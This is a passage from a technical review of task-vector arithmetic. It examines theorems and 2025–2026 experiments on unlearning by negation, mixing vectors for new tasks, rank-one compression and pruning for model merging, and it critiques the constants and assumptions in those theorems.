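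On one CLIP model, this reduced average accuracy on eight tasks to 20.76%, compared with 23.63% for the best single vector, while ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same (60.36% and 60.60%). On CIFAR-10, the average gap from the retrained model fell from 1.62 to 1.07 percentage points. In the theory's terms, the method may work by reducing β, because accidental components of one training run are unlikely to have the same sign in all the others. Kim and colleagues did not vary the correlation between tasks, so they did not test the three cases of Theorem 2.

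Two methods from 2026 deal with the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined the 30 largest entries of a negated task vector. Most of them pointed in a direction that raises the loss on the data to keep. They give each parameter its own weight:

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

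Here g_f is the gradient of the loss on the data to forget, and g_r is the gradient on the data to retain. A parameter with g_f = 3 and g_r = 1 keeps 75% of its change. A second version squares the gradients, which raises this to 90%.

They tested both versions on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, using a one-billion-parameter language model that had learned about all the authors together. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value that compares the edited model with one trained without the authors to be forgotten, and is at best 0. Averaged over three tasks, it improved from −6.17 with plain negation to −0.69 and −0.87 with the two versions. Model utility rose from 0.495 to 0.556 and 0.562, compared with 0.596 for the reference model. However, slightly more of the unwanted text could still be extracted than after plain negation.

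The theory predicts this pattern for aligned tasks, where negation damages what the tasks have in common. But Cai and colleagues did not measure task correlation, so they cannot say whether the damage grows with it. They also found that scaling the whole vector by a single constant below 1 gave reasonable results only when they chose the constant carefully.

In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) construct a vector for unlearning without fine-tuning a separate model on the data to forget. They record the inputs to each layer of the trained network for the forget data and the retain data, and find the main directions in each. The vector removes the weight changes along the forget directions, with a penalty wherever those directions overlap with the retain directions.

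Tang and colleagues report a score that equals 1 if the edited model's accuracies match those of a retrained one. For networks that started from pre-trained weights, plain negation scored 0.858 on the image dataset CIFAR-100 and 0.789 on TinyImageNet, Kim and colleagues' method scored 0.860 and 0.816, and Tang and colleagues' method scored 0.985 and 0.990. They attribute the difference to overlap, and when they removed the penalty for overlap, almost all of their method's gain over a simpler projection disappeared.

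Of the later results, this one best supports the idea that overlap limits negation. However, it does not test the theory's prediction about sign, because the penalty depends on the square of the overlap and so penalizes positive and negative overlap equally. Theorem 2 implies that subtracting a contradictory task's vector can help the task being kept.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, studied conflicting vectors in a different problem, where requests to forget arrive one after another. They found that a later request can bring back what an earlier one removed. The approximate margins suggest that this happens because the vectors conflict. If two tasks have α = −0.5, subtracting the second task's vector adds 0.5 to the margin on the first task and so undoes part of the first edit. Lin and colleagues keep only the largest entries of each negated vector. For each weight, they then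 add up the kept entries from all requests and average only those with the same sign as the sum.

They did not compare their method with plain negation. The nearest baseline is a simple average of the negated vectors, which they tested by having CLIP forget five classes of images in turn. With the simple average, accuracy on the first class rose from 0% to 16% by the fifth request, and the average change across classes was 4.80 percentage points. With their method, the average change was 0.00 and the combined score for forgetting and retention was higher (95.98 against 88.94), but accuracy on the retained classes was lower (54.33% against 57.75%).

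These results are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that conflict was the cause. If the simple average divides by the number of requests, each vector gets weaker as more requests arrive, and that alone could bring back old knowledge. Lin and colleagues' method largely avoids this dilution because, at each weight, it averages only the vectors with nonzero values there.

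## Can task vectors be mixed for a new task, and can they be compressed?

Sometimes nobody has made a vector for the task a user cares about, but vectors for related tasks exist. Theorem 3 gives conditions under which a mixture of those vectors can do the new task. Li and colleagues assume that the patterns of the known tasks, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, are at right angles to one another, because Ilharco and colleagues had found real task vectors to be nearly orthogonal. They write the new task's pattern as

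μ′ = Σ γᵢμᵢ + κμ⊥

Here γᵢ is the correlation between the new task and known task i. The new task is out-of-domain because part of its pattern lies along μ⊥, a direction perpendicular to every known pattern. All patterns have length 1, so Σγᵢ² + κ² = 1.

The merged model is Ψ(0) + Σ λᵢΔΨᵢ. Its error on the new task is at most of order ε if, for some c between 0 and 1,

Σ λᵢγᵢ ≥ 1 + c

Σ λᵢγᵢ² ≥ 1 + c

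|λᵢ|β ≤ c for every i

The first two conditions extend the α and α² rule for addition to several vectors. The first applies to the perceptron (the matrix V) and ensures a large enough margin with the right sign. The second applies to the attention matrix W and ensures that the network still concentrates on the tokens that decide the label. The third limits the errors that each vector introduces. The unseen part contributes to neither sum, because the network learned nothing about it from fine-tuning on the known tasks.

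Suppose γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.6. With both coefficients at 1, the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 0.72. If c = 0.02, both coefficients have to rise to about 1.42. The attention condition is harder to meet for aligned tasks because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

Weakly related tasks need large coefficients. A single known task with γ = 0.3 requires λ to be at least 1.02/0.09, or about 11.3. With ten such tasks, each coefficient needs to be only about 1.13. The third condition can rule out large coefficients. If β = 0.01 and c = 0.02, for example, no coefficient may exceed 2 in absolute value. The condition applies to each vector separately, and the proof does not add up the errors from different vectors, which could matter when there are many vectors.

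### When no mixture meets the conditions

Li and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that a mixture can succeed as long as the new task is not irrelevant to every known task. In their slides, Li and colleagues refer to a "non-empty region" of suitable coefficients. But the proof contains an exception. If every γᵢ equals the same negative number k, then

Σ λᵢγᵢ = k Σ λᵢ and Σ λᵢγᵢ² = k² Σ λᵢ

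The first sum is positive only if the coefficients add up to a negative number, and the second only if they add up to a positive one. No choice of coefficients makes both sums positive, because a single coefficient scales both parts of a task vector. Subtracting a contradictory vector corrects the labels but turns attention away from the relevant tokens.

The exception also covers a case the proof omits, where some γᵢ are zero and the rest share one negative value. This happens, for example, when only one known task is related to the new task and the two conflict. Separate coefficients for W and V would avoid the problem, but task arithmetic allows only one coefficient per task vector. With γ = −0.5 and c = 0.02, for instance, a coefficient of 4.08 on W and −2.04 on V would meet both conditions.

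Two contradictory tasks can be enough if their correlations differ. For γ = (−0.3, −0.8), coefficients of about −12.2 and 3.3 meet the first two conditions. Subtracting the weakly contradictory vector corrects the labels, while adding the strongly contradictory one maintains the attention. Smaller coefficients would not meet these conditions, so with c = 0.02 the third condition requires β below about 0.0016.

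Li (2025), in *Theoretical Perspectives of Efficient Learning for Large Foundation Models*, presents a similar result for in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A new pattern is again a weighted sum of known ones, and the guarantee requires the weights to add up to at least 1. Nobody can adjust those weights, so the new pattern has to be positively related to the old ones overall. But with task vectors, a user can give a conflicting task a negative coefficient.

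### A mixture for coloured digits

Li and colleagues tested mixing on three more coloured-digit datasets. The share of odd digits that are red is 85% in task 1, 5% in task 2 and 90% in the target task. The even digits have the opposite proportions. The target's colour pattern is therefore close to task 1's and nearly the reverse of task 2's. They tried every pair of coefficients from −2 to 3 in steps of 0.2, which makes 676 mixtures.

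They estimated γ₁ = 0.792 and γ₂ = −0.637 by comparing model outputs, as they had done for α. The two sums in the table come from these estimates.

| Model | λ₁, λ₂ | Σλᵢγᵢ | Σλᵢγᵢ² | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 vector alone | 1, 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 88.10% |
| Task 2 vector alone | 0, 1 | −0.64 | 0.41 | 45.06% |
| Best mixture | 1.2, −0.6 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 91.74% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | none | none | none | 92.21% |

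The accuracies and estimates in the table are assumed to come from the same runs. Li and colleagues report them in different sections and don't explicitly say that the runs are the same, but in both sections the target task is aligned with task 1 and contradicts task 2.

The best mixture came within half a percentage point of direct fine-tuning and beat the better single vector by 3.64 points. As in the addition test, Li and colleagues appear to have chosen the mixture using the same accuracy they report. A model using only colour would also reach 90% accuracy on this target. Subtracting a vector that had learned "red means even" strengthens the rule "red means odd", so the mixture may have improved mainly by relying more on colour.

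Li and colleagues use c = 0.02, so the theorem requires both sums to be at least 1.02. The best mixture meets the first condition but not the second. With these estimates, any mixture that meets both has λ₁ of at least about 1.48. To compare the theorem with their heatmap of accuracies, they replaced 1 + c with 0.2 + c, arguing that a practical classifier may need a smaller margin than the hinge loss requires. The best mixture passes this relaxed test, and the region of mixtures that pass it resembles the triangle of high accuracy on the heatmap.

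That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues do not derive the value 0.2 and their argument about margins supports relaxing the first condition more than the second, which is about attention.

The best mixture is also consistent with the theorem, whose conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the ten-token example, 0.51 times the usual attention score would still give the four μ tokens about 78% of the attention. The table suggests the first sum mattered more here, since the best mixture has higher accuracy than the task 1 vector alone despite a lower attention sum.

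The estimates also do not quite fit the theory's geometry, because their squares add up to 1.03 and the theorem allows at most 1. This small excess confirms that the estimates are rough.

### A formula for the coefficients

The appendix offers a way to calculate coefficients without a search:

λᵢ = C · (γᵢ/√Σγ² + γᵢ²/√Σγ⁴)

C = (1 + c)√Σγ⁴ / (√Σγ² · √Σγ⁴ + Σγ³)

The first term in the brackets points in the direction that raises the first sum fastest, and the second term does the same for the second sum. The formula gives a direction midway between the two, and C sets the overall size.

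For the coloured digits, the printed formula gives coefficients of about (1.24, −0.06). The first sum is then exactly 1.02, but the second is only 0.75, so the printed constant C is too small. This constant always makes the first sum equal to 1 + c and the second equal to (1 + c)√Σγ⁴/√Σγ². The second sum is therefore below 1 + c whenever the new task's pattern differs from every known pattern and its opposite. Multiplying C by √Σγ²/√Σγ⁴, about 1.36 here, corrects the formula. The coefficients become about (1.68, −0.09), both still below the limit of 2, and the sums become 1.39 and 1.02.

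The repaired formula meets the theorem's conditions but hardly uses the task 2 vector, while the best mixture in the experiment subtracted 0.6 times that vector. Li and colleagues do not report an accuracy for the formula's coefficients.

A more basic obstacle to using the formula is that Li and colleagues estimated γ by comparing each known task's model with a model fine-tuned on the target task. Anyone who has that model does not need a mixture. The theorem explains why some mixtures succeed, but it doesn't provide a way to find one for a task without a fine-tuned model. A search over coefficients needs only labelled examples of the target task, but it soon becomes impractical as vectors are added. With ten vectors, the same grid would contain more than 10¹⁴ mixtures.

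### Why a task vector is nearly rank one

A task vector has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing vectors for many tasks takes a lot of space. Two corollaries suggest that most of that space is unnecessary.

The first concerns rank. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so a 1,000 × 1,000 one can be stored as 2,000 numbers instead of a million. In the theory, each task has only one pattern, so the change in W is roughly a multiple of μμᵀ, which has rank one. The change in V is roughly uμᵀ, where u lists each row's length and sign, and this also has rank one.

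Corollary 1 states how close the approximation is. It measures distance by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

distance for W ≤ Mε + 1/log M

distance for V ≤ ε/δ

M is the number of neutral vectors, and δ is the average share of label-relevant tokens. All three theorems still hold for rank-one versions of the task vectors if ε is replaced by (log(1/η) + 1/δ)ε, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the error is about five times as large, ignoring constants.

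With M = 1,000, the second term in the bound for W is about 0.14, however accurate the fine-tuning is. (The proof bounds the squared distance by a term of this size, so the bound on the distance itself should have 1/√log M instead, or about 0.38.) To keep the first term equally small, Li and colleagues require ε to be below 1/(M log M), or about 0.00014. Their condition on batch size would then require about 330 million examples per batch, again ignoring constants.

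Real tasks usually depend on more than one pattern. Li and colleagues expect the necessary rank to grow with the number of patterns but stay far below the model's width.

Li and co-authors cite their book experiment with LoRA, where negation gave similar results, as evidence for the corollary. But LoRA allows only low-rank changes (here of rank 32), so the experiment shows that a vector trained under this restriction can work. It does not show the corollary's claim that an ordinary task vector is close to low rank. A direct test would keep only the largest components of a vector from full fine-tuning and measure the edited model again.

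### Why small rows can go

By Corollary 2, a constant fraction of the m rows of V in a task vector have length at least of order 1/√m. The rest have length at most of order √(log B/B)/√m, where B is the batch size. With B = 1,000, the short rows are at most about a twelfth as long as the long ones, ignoring constants. Pruning the short rows (setting them to zero) changes the output only by a factor of order ε, so all three theorems still hold.

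The difference in length comes from the random starting weights. Some neurons happen to respond to the right label's tokens from the start, and every batch moves them in the same direction. Updates to the other neurons largely cancel out within a batch, and more completely in larger batches.

The corollary does not specify how much to prune, since a "constant fraction" could be 10% or 90%. Li and colleagues see it as support for two existing methods, TIES and DARE, but did not test pruning themselves. It fits TIES better because TIES keeps the largest entries of each vector. DARE drops entries at random and enlarges the rest, so a result about small rows does not explain why DARE works.

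### Pruning to protect other skills

Hongkang Li and Meng Wang, who co-wrote the paper, later studied pruning in *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). That work addresses the problem that merged models often do worse than the pre-trained model on tasks outside the merge.

Their theoretical argument uses the same one-layer network and builds on Corollary 2. They compare each neuron's weights in one task vector with the average over K task vectors. The distance from the average is larger by a factor of order √K for a neuron that has learned a task's pattern than for one that has not. Weights close to the average therefore probably contain little task-specific information.

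The method applies this idea to whole layers. For each task, it marks the 70% of layers that differ least from the average. If it marks a layer for every task, the merged model uses that layer's pre-trained weights.

Zhang and colleagues merged CLIP models for eight image tasks and tested them on 13 other datasets. The table gives average accuracies for the smaller of their two main models.

| Model | Eight merged tasks | 13 other datasets |
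|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 69.1% | 51.3% |
| Their method | 72.8% | 60.9% |
| Pruning the smallest individual weights | 71.7% | 56.4% |
| Pruning the layers with the smallest weights | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| DARE | 49.1% | 61.5% |
| Simple averaging of the models | 65.8% | 61.3% |

Their method recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on the other datasets and also raised accuracy on the merged tasks. On the larger model the gains were smaller, with accuracy rising from 66.3% to 67.9% on the other datasets and from 84.5% to 85.6% on the merged tasks.

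Pruning the smallest individual weights also improved both figures, which fits the idea behind Corollary 2. But removing whole layers by size left a model hardly better than the pre-trained one on the merged tasks.

Simple averaging did as well as their method on the other datasets. This is task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1/8 for each vector, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 0.3. Much of the recovery may therefore come from changing the pre-trained model less. The clearer advantage of their method is its accuracy on the merged tasks.

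The theoretical argument also assumes that each task has its own pattern. Aligned tasks could change the same neurons in the same way, and the method might then discard useful changes because they are shared.

These experiments do not test Theorem 3, because Zhang and colleagues did not choose coefficients to suit a new task. The theorem assumes that the pre-trained model has no skills, so everything it can do on a new task has to come from the vectors. CLIP could already do many of the other tasks, and the vectors mostly made it worse at them.
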